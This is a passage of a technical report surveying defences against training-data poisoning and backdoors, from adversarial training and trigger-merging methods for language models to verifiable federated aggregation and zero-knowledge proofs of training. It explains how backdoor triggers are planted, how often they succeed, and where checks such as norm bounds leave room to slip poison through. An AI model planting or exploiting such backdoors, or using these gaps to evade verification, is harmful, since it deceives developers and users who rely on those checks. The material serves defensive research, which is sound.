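This is to be expected if the defender's search can remove the trigger. Suppose the attacker adds a small mark to a picture of a 3 and labels it 7. If the search can erase the mark, the model has to label the same picture both 3 and 7. It can't do both, and the many correctly labelled 3s outweigh the few poisoned ones. The contradiction also shows in the training results, where the share of training examples that an alteration could make the model get wrong rose from 9 per cent with no corrupted data to 13 per cent with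 5 per cent corrupted data, and to 41 per cent in the most heavily corrupted case.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of alteration and concluded that the kind matters as much as the size. Training on spatial alterations, which move the contents of a picture instead of changing its brightness, gave notable protection against patch triggers. They also report that combining different kinds of alteration gave satisfactory protection against several types of backdoor.

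Tao and colleagues found the same dependence in a test without a backdoor. Each training picture showed a handwritten digit above a colour photograph, and either half was enough to determine the class. Ordinarily trained models used only the digit, so their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when the digits no longer matched the photographs. Adversarial training that allowed moderate changes to every pixel didn't help. Accuracy rose to about 90 per cent when the search could change the digit completely but not the photograph. However, the experimenters knew which part of the picture was misleading, and a developer facing an unknown trigger wouldn't know which part to let the search change.

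### Training against simulated poisons

A different approach is to simulate the poisoning itself during training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, did this mainly against targeted poisoning. The defender doesn't know which picture the attacker wants the model to misclassify, so the method practises on others. For each batch of training data, the computer does the following:

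1. It randomly assigns each example to one of two groups. In most of the experiments, an example had a 75 per cent chance of joining the group that would play the part of the poison. The rest played the part of the targets.
2. It picks a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison group.
3. It alters the poison group, within a limit ε, so that training on it would teach the model this wrong label. One way of doing so, gradient matching, makes the gradient from the poison group point in the same direction as the gradient from the wrongly labelled targets.
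4. It trains the model on the altered poison group and the unaltered targets together, all with their correct labels.

The attack in the third step uses only five rounds of computation, while a real attacker might use 250. The defender has the advantage of computing the attack on the actual model, whereas a real attacker has to guess what that model will look like.

Geiping and colleagues tested seven combinations of attack and training procedure. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 56 to 100 per cent of trials. After training against gradient matching, they succeeded in 0 to 10 per cent, even when the attack worked differently from gradient matching. Where possible, the attacker knew about the defence and prepared the poison on a model trained in the same way. The figures are imprecise because each experiment had 20 trials. An attack that failed all 20 times could still have a true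 success rate as high as 14 per cent.

Filters can do better when the poisoned examples cluster together. The next table shows one such case, in which the developer retrained only the last layer of an already trained network and 1 per cent of the data were poisoned. The filter was also given the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer wouldn't know.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
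|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.0 | 8 |
| Spectral signatures | 0 | 92.1 | 9 |
| Adversarial training, limit 8/255 | 5 | 77.8 | 42 |
| Simulated poisons | 10 | 88.6 | 40 |

In this test, the filter was better in every respect. But when Geiping and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch, simulated poisons protected it much better than filters did. The simulated poisons reduced the attack's success even when the attacker had altered every picture in a class, a case that filters can't handle.

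Training on random patches gave partial protection against patch triggers, and more than training on calculated worst-case patches. Geiping and colleagues added a small trigger to 5 per cent of the training pictures, either a noisy checkerboard or the Firefox logo. Without a defence, the checkerboard worked in 70 per cent of tests and the logo in 80 per cent. Calculating the worst possible patch during training took six hours and left the rates at 63 and 80 per cent. Pasting in random pieces of other training pictures took no longer than ordinary training and reduced both rates to 26 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. Random noise patches reduced the checkerboard's rate to 30 per cent, but the logo's only to 66 per cent.

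### The costs

With *k* steps of search, each training step needs *k* gradient calculations for the inputs and one for the weights, so a ten-step search takes about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. Single-step methods take about twice as much, though the ensemble version also requires training the other models. In tests by Geiping and colleagues, ordinary training took 8 minutes and adversarial training took 42, about five times as long.

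The loss of accuracy is often harder to accept. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, it was about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10. Fowl and colleagues quote another group's results on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent. Those models were trained on clean data, and Fowl and colleagues expect a further loss on poisoned data. Tao and colleagues add that adversarial training may increase the differences in accuracy between groups, which average accuracy does not show.

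Adversarial training has these drawbacks whether or not anyone attacks. Where attackers control a few per cent of the data and want to lower overall accuracy, it could easily do more harm than the attack itself. It is easier to justify when the finished model must also withstand inputs altered at test time, because the same procedure then serves both purposes.

### Harmless triggers in language models

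The theorem doesn't carry over easily to text, where a trigger can be any word or phrase and need not lie within a small distance ε of ordinary input. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10¹⁵ possibilities, so a search for harmful prompts may never find it. Researchers found in 2024 that adversarial training did not remove backdoors they had planted in language models. Souly and colleagues report that planted backdoors also survived standard post-training, especially in larger models.

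Some recent defences plant triggers of their own. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a harmless trigger to 20 to 30 per cent of the fine-tuning examples and gives them new labels. In a task that sorts film reviews into negative and positive, for example, the two labels become four, and the harmless trigger always goes with the two new ones. Once the model is in use, the operator adds the harmless trigger to every input and translates the new label back to the original one. A hostile trigger that makes the model answer "negative" should then have little effect, because the model has learnt to choose between the new labels when the harmless trigger is present. For tasks that require written answers, the method adds a fixed phrase to the start of the answer instead of using new labels.

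In tests on film reviews, hostile triggers that had worked almost every time succeeded in 0.3 to 14 per cent of attempts on the Qwen-3 model and 4 to 11 per cent on LLaMA-3.1, while accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent. But the operator has to add the harmless trigger each time. The method seems to override the hostile backdoor without removing it, so anyone who obtained the model and ran it without that trigger might still be exposed.

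Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, try to remove the backdoor itself. The developer picks four short nonsense triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", and pairs each with a string of random words. These examples replace 4 per cent of the training data. This is meant to make the model process hostile and harmless triggers similarly, so that breaking its response to the harmless ones also breaks its response to the hostile ones. In a second stage, the developer adds the harmless triggers to 128 hand-checked examples and trains the model to prefer the proper answer over the random words. Users of the finished model don't need to add anything. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also uses known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones.

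Kim and Lee found some evidence for their explanation. They measured how each trigger shifted the model's internal results, and found that between a fifth and two fifths of the shift from one kind of trigger lay in the main directions of the other. For random directions, the figure would have been a thousandth or less. This partial overlap doesn't fully account for how well the defence worked. Before the defence, hostile triggers made Llama2-7B abusive in 84 to 96 per cent of tests. Afterwards, they did so in less than 1 per cent, and the results for Qwen3-8B were similar. Qwen3-8B followed instructions correctly in 77 to 81 per cent of tests, compared with 90 per cent for a model trained on clean data.

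The defence was sensitive to the number of harmless triggers. On a smaller model, two or four of them kept the success of all four attacks below 2 per cent. One attack worked 99 per cent of the time with a single trigger, and all four worked in 39 to 97 per cent of tests with six. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to respond strangely to anything unusual. This sensitivity is a serious practical problem, because a developer who doesn't know the hostile trigger can't test whether the chosen number has worked.

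The conditions also favoured the defence because the attacker had poisoned 20 per cent of the fine-tuning data, which gives the model many chances to connect hostile and harmless triggers. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents during pretraining would be a harder test. So would the attacks that Sun and colleagues audited, in which a type of task sets off the planted behaviour and the input contains no separate trigger for a harmless one to merge with.

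## How can a server check updates that it cannot see?

Secure aggregation protects clients' data by hiding each client's update from the server, so the server can't filter out harmful ones. Suppose 99 clients send 1 for some weight and another sends −10,000. The server sees only the total, −9,901, and can't tell which client to exclude.

According to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, a solution must check every update, add up only those that pass, and reveal nothing to the server except the sum. Their system EIFFeL and its successors do this with secret sharing, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

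### Secret sharing

Secret sharing splits a number into shares that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. Suppose a client wants to split the number 5 among three others. It calculates modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. It picks two shares at random, 3 and 9, and then chooses 4 as the third, because 3 + 9 + 4 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5. Someone who holds only 3 and 9 learns nothing about the secret, since the missing share could be any number from 0 to 10 and each would give a different secret.

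The holders can also add secrets without knowing them. Suppose a second client splits the number 4 into 1, 6 and 8. Each holder adds its two shares, which gives 4, 4 and 1 modulo 11. These totals add up to 9, the sum of 5 and 4. A server that receives only the three totals can work out the sum but neither of the original numbers. In federated learning, the clients do this for every weight, using a prime much larger than 11.

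In this simple scheme, one missing or false share ruins the result. Shamir's secret sharing avoids this by making the secret the value of a line or curve at *x* = 0. To share 5 so that any two holders can recover it, the client picks a random slope, say 2, and calculates 5 + 2*x* modulo 11. Holders 1 to 4 receive the values at *x* = 1 to 4, which are 7, 9, 0 and 2. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret. One point alone fits every possible secret. If holder 3 lies and reports 1, the other three points still lie on one line, so the server can identify the false share and ignore it. Curves of higher degree raise the number of holders needed to recover the secret.

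### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short value that fixes a number in advance without revealing it. Several of these systems use Pedersen commitments, which have the form

C = gˣ × hʳ

Here *x* is the hidden number, *r* is a random number that the client keeps secret, and *g* and *h* are public. In a toy version with *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, calculated modulo 23, the commitment to 5 with *r* = 7 is 18. The commitment to 4 with *r* = 3 is also 18, so 18 doesn't reveal which number the client chose. With numbers this small, a dishonest client could find the second pair and change its answer later. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method could find a second pair in a practical amount of time.

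Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two committed numbers. The commitment to 4 with *r* = 2 is 6, and 18 × 6 is 16 modulo 23, which is also the commitment to 9 with *r* = 9. A server can therefore work with sums of committed numbers before anyone reveals them.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For a norm bound, the client proves that the squares of the numbers in its update add up to no more than a limit. The difficult part is proving that it squared the numbers correctly.

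EIFFeL uses a proof that checks all the multiplications at once. Suppose an update has only two numbers, 3 and 4. The client finds the line that equals 3 at *x* = 1 and 4 at *x* = 2, which is f(x) = x + 2, and calculates h(x) = (x + 2)², which equals the squares, 9 and 16, at the same two points. The verifiers pick a random point, such as 7, and check that f(7) × f(7) equals h(7). Here both are 81. If the client had used a different h of the same degree to make a square look smaller, the two sides could agree at no more than two points, so a random point would almost certainly reveal the false h. The verifiers do these checks on shares and never see the update or its squares. In EIFFeL's tests, the chance of accepting a false proof was of the order of one in a trillion.

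### EIFFeL step by step

EIFFeL's clients verify each other's updates, so the operator doesn't need a second, independent server. With *n* clients, of which at most *m* are malicious, a round of training goes as follows:

1. Each client posts a public key on a bulletin board that everyone can read. The server posts the check that updates must pass, such as a norm bound.
2. Each client splits every number in its update into *n* shares, any *m* + 1 of which are enough to recover it. It splits its proof in the same way and encrypts each share for one recipient. It also posts values that let recipients test whether their shares are consistent.
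3. The clients test the shares they received and flag the senders of bad ones. The server then announces a random point, and each client calculates a short summary of its share of every other client's proof. The server combines the summaries, corrects false ones and excludes any client whose proof fails.
4. Each remaining client adds up its shares of the accepted updates and sends the totals to the server, which recovers the sum.

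A rejected update never enters the sum, so training continues without it. In a system that only detects a bad update and stops, a single malicious client could block every round.

Malicious clients can also make false accusations. If more than *m* clients accuse a sender, at least one of them must be honest, so the server excludes the sender. If fewer do, the sender has to publish the shares it made for its accusers, and anyone can test them. If the shares pass, the accusers must use them, and if they fail, the server excludes the sender. At most *m* shares of an honest client's update can become public this way, and recovering anything about the update takes *m* + 1.

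The method requires *m* to be less than (*n* − 1)/3, rounded down, so it tolerates up to 32 malicious clients among 100. The limit comes from the error correction in the third step. The server needs *m* + 1 correct points to determine the curve and two more for every false point, or 3*m* + 1 in all. Only the other *n* − 1 clients can supply these points. If between a third and a half of the clients are malicious, EIFFeL can still detect bad updates but can't remove them.

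If the server excludes an honest client, that client can prove from the posted summaries that it passed the check, and the others then stop the protocol. Clients also have to register their identities. Otherwise, a server could invent 99 clients, subtract their updates from the sum and recover the update of the only real client.

### How EIFFeL performed

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested EIFFeL with 100 clients, 10 per cent of them malicious (5 per cent in the two backdoor attacks). The four checks were a norm bound, a limit on the distance from a reference update, and two tests that mainly compare an update's direction with a reference. The server calculated the limits from 10,000 clean public images. On three sets of small images, including MNIST, the models under attack were about as accurate as when the server could see the updates and applied the same checks.

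On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 7 per cent lower. To save time, the clients had first compressed their updates by random projection, which replaces many numbers with a smaller set of random mixtures and roughly preserves lengths and angles. This reduced each update to the CIFAR-10 model, which has 273,000 weights, to 10,000 numbers.

A round took 2.4 seconds on MNIST, with updates compressed from 60,000 numbers to 1,000, and 20.5 seconds on CIFAR-10. Each client transferred 13.3 megabytes on MNIST and 132 megabytes on CIFAR-10. With updates of 1,000 numbers, the time rose from 1.1 seconds for 50 clients to 10.4 seconds for 250. These overheads are practical for small models and moderate numbers of clients, but they grow in proportion to the length of the update and roughly with the square of the number of clients.

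### What a proved norm bound achieves

Suppose every accepted update has a length of at most B, and 10 of 100 clients are malicious. Compare the resulting average with the one the server would have got if those ten had sent honest updates of permitted length. Each false update can differ from the honest one it replaces by at most 2B, which happens when both have length B and point in opposite directions. The ten differences add up to at most 20B, and dividing by 100 gives

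10 × 2B ÷ 100 = 0.2B

However, the bound B must be loose enough to accept honest updates, which can be long even when their average is short. In the earlier example with a million weights, a typical honest update lay about 1,000σ from the mean. If that mean is close to zero, B must be at least about 1,000σ. Ten false updates of this length that all point in the same direction pass the check and can together shift the average by 100σ in every round.

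A norm bound works best against attacks that need very long updates. In one such attack, the attacker trains a backdoored model, then sends a greatly magnified update so that this model replaces the shared one after averaging. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments on handwritten characters in which a norm bound was effective against this attack. It also cites evidence that a norm bound fails against attackers who take part repeatedly and target unusual inputs. Few honest clients have examples of such inputs, so honest updates do little to correct the model's behaviour on them. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a norm bound did as well as more elaborate rules, but their finding concerned overall accuracy, so it does not show that a norm bound prevents these backdoors.

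### Masks that cancel out

EIFFeL needs so much bandwidth because every client sends a share of every number to every other client. Bell and colleagues avoid this by hiding updates with masks. Two clients agree on a random mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. If they hold 5 and 4 and their mask is 6, they send 0 and 9 modulo 11. The sum is still 9. Each pair can generate masks for a whole update from one short shared key, so masking hardly increases the amount of data they send.

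A client must now prove that its update respects the bound and that its masks match those of its partners. Without the second proof, it could prove that its update is small and then use a false mask to change the sum.

In ACORN-detect, the clients jointly prove that all the masks cancel, and the server stops the round if the proof fails. In ACORN-robust, each pair of clients commits to its common mask, so a mismatch lets the server find and exclude the cheating client as long as one partner is honest. Two malicious partners could hide each other's cheating. To prevent this, clients must commit to shares of their random values before they learn who their partners are, and the server removes cheating clients over several further exchanges.

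Bell and colleagues calculated the traffic for 1,000 clients that each send an update of 262,144 numbers. Sending the updates without protection takes 705 kilobytes per client. With 5 per cent of clients malicious and 5 per cent dropping out, ACORN-detect takes 1,032 kilobytes and ACORN-robust takes 1,350. When both shares rise to 33 per cent, ACORN-detect needs only slightly more, but ACORN-robust needs 14 megabytes. They extrapolated that EIFFeL would need 240 gigabytes per client even at 5 per cent.

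The proofs still take considerable computation. A client running ACORN-detect on an ordinary laptop needed just under 80 seconds to prove that none of 250,000 numbers exceeded a limit. The privacy guarantee assumes that the server sends every client the same model, because a server can design a model to extract one client's data. Clients can guard against this by comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of the models they received.

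### Checking length with random samples

One way to reduce computation is to check only some of the numbers in each update. Bell and colleagues criticise an earlier system, zPROBE, for doing this in its experiments, since an attacker may need to change only one number and a spot check would probably miss it. RiseFL, which Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, avoids this problem because each of its samples depends on the whole update:

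1. The client commits to every number in its update, using the same secret random number *r* throughout. It secret-shares only *r*, which saves a great deal of work.
2. The server and clients generate *k* random vectors, each as long as the update, with entries drawn from a normal distribution.
3. The client multiplies each random vector by its update, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It proves that the squares of the *k* totals add up to no more than a limit.
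4. The server multiplies the accepted clients' commitments together. The clients reveal the sum of the accepted *r* values, which lets the server extract the sum of the updates.

The third step works because the square of each total equals, on average, the squared length of the update. With *k* = 1,000, the squares for an update of length B add up to about 1,000B². The limit has to be higher to allow for chance, and Zhu and colleagues set it at about 1,700B² so that an honest update fails with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸.

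The margin also helps attackers a little. By the formula in Zhu and colleagues' theorem, an update 20 per cent over the bound will nearly always pass. One 40 per cent over passes about once in a thousand attempts, and one 50 per cent over about once in a billion. In practice, the system therefore enforces a limit of about 1.5B. Ten malicious clients among 100 could then move the average by 0.25B instead of 0.2B, which seems acceptable given the time saved.

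Zhu and colleagues ran four systems on the same computer, with 100 clients, at most 10 of them malicious. The table shows the results for updates of 100,000 numbers. RoFL is an earlier system that proves a bound on each number separately.

| System | Client time (seconds) | Server time (seconds) | Traffic per client (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 | 18.8 | 12,500 |
| RoFL | 502 | 8,563 | 36.6 |
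| ACORN | 261 | 5,091 | 0.3 |
| RiseFL | 9.3 | 219 | 3.5 |

RiseFL took the least client time, ACORN sent the least data, and EIFFeL required the least server computation. On updates of a million numbers, RiseFL took 79 seconds per client and 22 minutes on the server, while the other three systems ran out of memory.

These figures are useful for comparing the four systems with each other, but not with measurements made elsewhere. For updates of 10,000 numbers, Zhu and colleagues measured 161 seconds of client time for EIFFeL, whereas Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had earlier measured about 11. Zhu's team used a laptop processor, while the earlier team used cloud servers. Processor speed can't explain why traffic also differed, at 1,250 megabytes for Zhu's team and 132 for the earlier team, so the two teams must have implemented or configured EIFFeL differently.

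### Fewer rounds and missing clients

In each round of communication, the server has to wait for slow phones, and some phones lose their connection. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ACORN-robust takes 6 + log *n* rounds, or between 9 and 13 in practice with 1,000 clients, while the Armadillo protocol always takes three.

Armadillo's clients encrypt their updates in a way that lets the server add them up without decrypting them first. The server can then decrypt the total with the sum of the clients' keys, without knowing any single key. A key contains at most about a thousand numbers, however long the update is, so it's much easier to share than the update. Each client splits its key into shares for a small committee drawn at random from all the clients. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the total to the server, which uses these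 totals to recover the sum of the keys.

The client also proves that it encrypted its update correctly, respected the norm bound and split its key properly. If a committee member receives a bad share anyway, it can send the server a complaint with a proof. The server then tells the whole committee to leave out that client. Otherwise, the members might add up shares from different sets of clients, and their totals wouldn't combine into a usable key.

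If a client disappears before sending its update, the server ignores it. If a committee member disappears, the others can still recover the key, provided enough remain. EIFFeL, by contrast, treats a client as a cheat if it fails to send its summaries in the third step.

The table compares the designs. The round counts come from Ma and colleagues, except for RiseFL's. Zhu and colleagues report that count for their own system, and they may have counted rounds differently.

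| System | Rounds | Response to a bad update | Clients that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | Removes it | Excluded if they fail to verify others |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | Stops the round | Tolerates a limited share |
| ACORN-robust | 6 + log *n* | Removes it | Tolerates a limited share, but traffic can rise steeply |
| RiseFL | 3 | Removes it | Last step needs *m* + 1 clients |
| Armadillo | 3 | Removes it | Ignored, if enough of the committee remains |

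Ma and colleagues report that an Armadillo client does about 1.6 times as much computation as an ACORN-robust client, but the server does less. Armadillo also uses fewer rounds, so it computed a sum up to 8.9 times as fast. They chose their parameters for at most 5 per cent malicious clients and 5 per cent dropouts. Their privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may spy on what it receives and collude with some clients. EIFFeL and RiseFL protect privacy even against a server that breaks the protocol.

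### Why Krum is hard to run on hidden updates

The checks so far apply to one update at a time, so a client can write the proof using only its own update and the public limit. With Krum, a client can't prove its own score because the score depends on the other clients' updates, which it isn't supposed to see.

The clients would have to calculate the scores together on shares. For 100 clients, each of Krum's 4,950 distances requires a multiplication for every number in the update, and finding the nearest neighbours and the lowest score takes many comparisons. An ordinary program saves time by taking different steps depending on which of two numbers is larger, but on hidden data those steps would reveal which number was larger. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that the computation must always follow the longest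 possible path, which makes even a single comparison require a lot of computation. The median has the same problem because it requires sorting.

BREA, an earlier system, runs MultiKrum on shared updates, but it reveals all the distances between them. If the server colludes with one client, it learns how far every honest update is from that client's own. All the clients also help calculate every distance, so part of the work grows with the cube of the number of clients. In Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, EIFFeL was 2.5 times as fast as BREA with 50 clients and 18.5 times as fast with 250. However, EIFFeL can't compare clients with each other, so the two systems don't give the same protection.

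Two systems from 2025 try to avoid this difficulty. *ByzSFL* has each client calculate how much weight its own update should receive in the average and prove in zero knowledge that the calculation is correct, so the server doesn't have to calculate the weights on encrypted data. This should suit rules that compare an update with a public reference better than rules like Krum, which need other clients' updates that the client doesn't have. *SLVR* uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate on shares, to test updates against the clients' private data, for example by measuring how accurate one client's model is on other clients' examples. This resembles the tests by Fang and colleagues that measured each update's effect on the model, but the server doesn't need any clean data of its own.

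### When the server can see the updates but others can't

Lesaignoux and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the server can read the updates and clients have no privacy from it. The clients and outside auditors want to check whether the server filtered and averaged the updates correctly, but they can't see other clients' updates. EIFFeL and RiseFL don't address this problem because they assume that the server's operator wants a sound model.

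The clients publish commitments to their updates and send the updates themselves privately to the server. The server scales the updates to equal length, averages them, and calculates how closely each one's direction matches the average. It discards updates whose match falls below a threshold and averages the rest. For every step, the server publishes a zero-knowledge proof tied to the commitments. Auditors check that the proofs cover every valid submission, so the server can't leave one out without being detected.

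This filter is easier to prove than Krum because it makes one comparison per client instead of one per pair of clients. However, it tests only an update's direction, so a very long update that points roughly the right way can pass unless another check limits its size.

The proofs don't reveal which updates the server rejected, or how many, which makes it harder for attackers to find the threshold by trial and error. In tests against several poisoning attacks, accuracy fell by less than 4 per cent on average, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes. Lesaignoux and colleagues left out secure aggregation, which would also have hidden the updates from the server, because they considered it too much for one paper.

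## Can a whole training run be proved correct?

The proofs in the previous section show that an update respects a limit, or that a server combined the updates as promised, but they don't show how anyone computed the updates. A company that pays an outside provider to train a model has the same problem on a larger scale, because the provider may take thousands of steps that the company never sees. Cryptographers have shown that the company can't, in general, solve this problem by examining the finished model.

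### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by checking the model's answers to inputs. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Roughly, the altered model treats part of each input as a possible signature and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and honest models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can do this in a practical amount of time, a standard assumption in cryptography.

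Someone who has the altered model's code might notice the part that checks signatures. But some simpler models compute random features of the input and then learn how much weight to give each one. In these models, the trainer can hide a backdoor even from a tester with complete access, including the weights and the training data, by running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampering only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. The conclusion is best supported for testers who see only the model's answers, because the result for testers with complete access doesn't cover deep networks in general.

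A user may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes two ways to do this. The first is randomised smoothing, in which the user runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 90 per cent of the noisy copies get the same answer, no change to the input shorter than about 0.64 can alter the result. A larger trigger may still work, and an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one.

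The second way needs a task with a known mathematical structure. Suppose a calculator gives a wrong answer only when someone asks for 7 + 5. The user can pick a random number *r*, ask for (7 + *r*) + (5 − *r*) instead, repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer. The planted error will almost never come up. Researchers have extended this idea to data that nearly follow a linear function or a polynomial, but Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any such structure. For language models, it therefore makes sense to look for a way to stop the trainer from planting the backdoor.

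### What a proof of training states

*ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models built from decision trees, defines a zero-knowledge proof of training by three properties. A trainer that followed the procedure can always produce a valid proof. Any trainer that produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the procedure yields the model. The proof reveals nothing about the dataset or the model beyond their commitments.

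*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for proving that a language model was fine-tuned correctly. The system uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains two matrices with 65,536 weights in all, instead of nearly 17 million, so there are far fewer changes to prove.

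Before training, the trainer publishes three short values. One is a hash, or fingerprint, of the starting weights. Another is a hash of a list of settings, such as the learning rates and the method of choosing each batch. The third is a commitment to the dataset. To make it, the trainer hashes every example, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. With 200,000 examples, the trainer can show that a particular example belongs to the dataset by supplying only 18 further hashes.

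For every training step, the trainer then proves that:

1. the batch comes from the committed dataset and follows the declared method of selection;
2. the loss and the gradients follow from that batch and the current weights;
3. the new weights follow from those gradients under the declared settings.

In the example at the start of this report, a gradient of 4 and a learning rate of 0.01 lowered a weight by 0.04. If the weight was 0.50 before the step, the proof is valid only if the new weight is 0.46, apart from rounding. Akgül's team uses AdamW, a version of gradient descent that also keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, so the proof has to cover these averages too.

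Each step's proof includes hashes of the weights before and after the step. The hash at the end of one step must match the hash at the start of the next, which stops the trainer from leaving out a step or swapping the weights between steps.

A run of 10,000 steps would produce 10,000 proofs of 220 kilobytes each, or 2.2 gigabytes in all. To reduce this total, the trainer merges the proofs in pairs. Each merged proof shows that both original proofs are valid and that the second run of steps starts where the first one ends. After 14 rounds of merging, one proof remains. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, merging 10,000 proofs took 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors. The final proof for a complete run was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 0.18 seconds.

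### How long the proofs take

Verification is quick in most of these systems, but producing the proofs is very slow. In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training, for logistic regression. Kaizen and ZKAudit, both from 2024, extended the idea to neural networks that classify images. The table's figures for these three systems come from the compilation in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and its last row comes from Akgül's team.

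| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, after an hour for the commitments | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | 5.5 minutes per step | 9 kB | 0.006 seconds |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million weights | 14.7 minutes per step | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |
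| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model with LoRA at rank 8 | 16.8 seconds per step | 4.1 MB | 0.18 seconds |

At these rates, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 102 days with Kaizen and 47 hours with Verifiable Fine-Tuning. Several machines can share the work, because each step can be proved before the proof of the previous step is finished. At LoRA rank 16, Verifiable Fine-Tuning's proving time rose to 31.2 seconds per step. The approximations that made the proofs possible also raised the fine-tuned models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent.

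The 16.8 seconds are hard to interpret without the size of the language model, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists as not reported. The same paper gives 122 to 249 seconds per step for another LoRA system, VeriLoRA, on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Verifiable Fine-Tuning may have a faster method, or it may have used a smaller model or more hardware.

VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training steps. Xia and colleagues explain that processors for machine learning are built to multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems calculate with whole numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result and gradient. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocated 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fitted on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the prover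 handled one layer at a time.

If the same ratio applied to pretraining, proving a one-month run would take more than 80 years on the same hardware, while repeating it would take another month. An auditor who is allowed to see the data and the weights will therefore nearly always do better by repeating the run. A proof is worth the extra computation mainly when the data have to stay secret, or when many people need to verify a model and don't trust the same auditor.

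### Proving a test result instead

Liang and colleagues reduced the cost by proving a different statement. The name zkLLMPoT stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but the system doesn't prove any training step. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on a piece of text, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the finished weights.
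3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts.
4. The trainer proves that the committed weights produce a stated loss on those texts.

The order matters because a trainer that knew the texts in advance could have trained the model on them. The procedure resembles a supervised exam, which shows how well a candidate did but not how the candidate prepared. (Strictly, the result applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights.)

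The time needed to produce and check a proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimated proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They measured separate operations on made-up numbers and added up the times, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. Verification took less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer has to do this only once per model.

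Such an exam can confirm that a model has learnt a subject. In earlier experiments that Liang's team cites, further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, far more than rounding could. The exam can't rule out a backdoor, because the auditor's texts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

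### Checking a matrix product

Most of the computation in training is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A verifier who can see the matrices can check a product without repeating the multiplication, using a method that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described in the 1970s. To check that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *r*, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares that product with *C* times *r*.

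Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the trainer claims 23 instead of 22. With *r* = (1, 1), *B* times *r* is (11, 15), and *A* times that result is (41, 93). The trainer's matrix times *r* is (42, 93), so the verifier has found the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both results would have been (19, 43) and the verifier would have missed the error.

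If each entry of *r* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, one check misses a false product at most half the time. The chance that 20 independent checks all miss it is less than one in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying them the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one check takes about 50 million. Twenty checks therefore take about a seventieth as many multiplications as computing the product.

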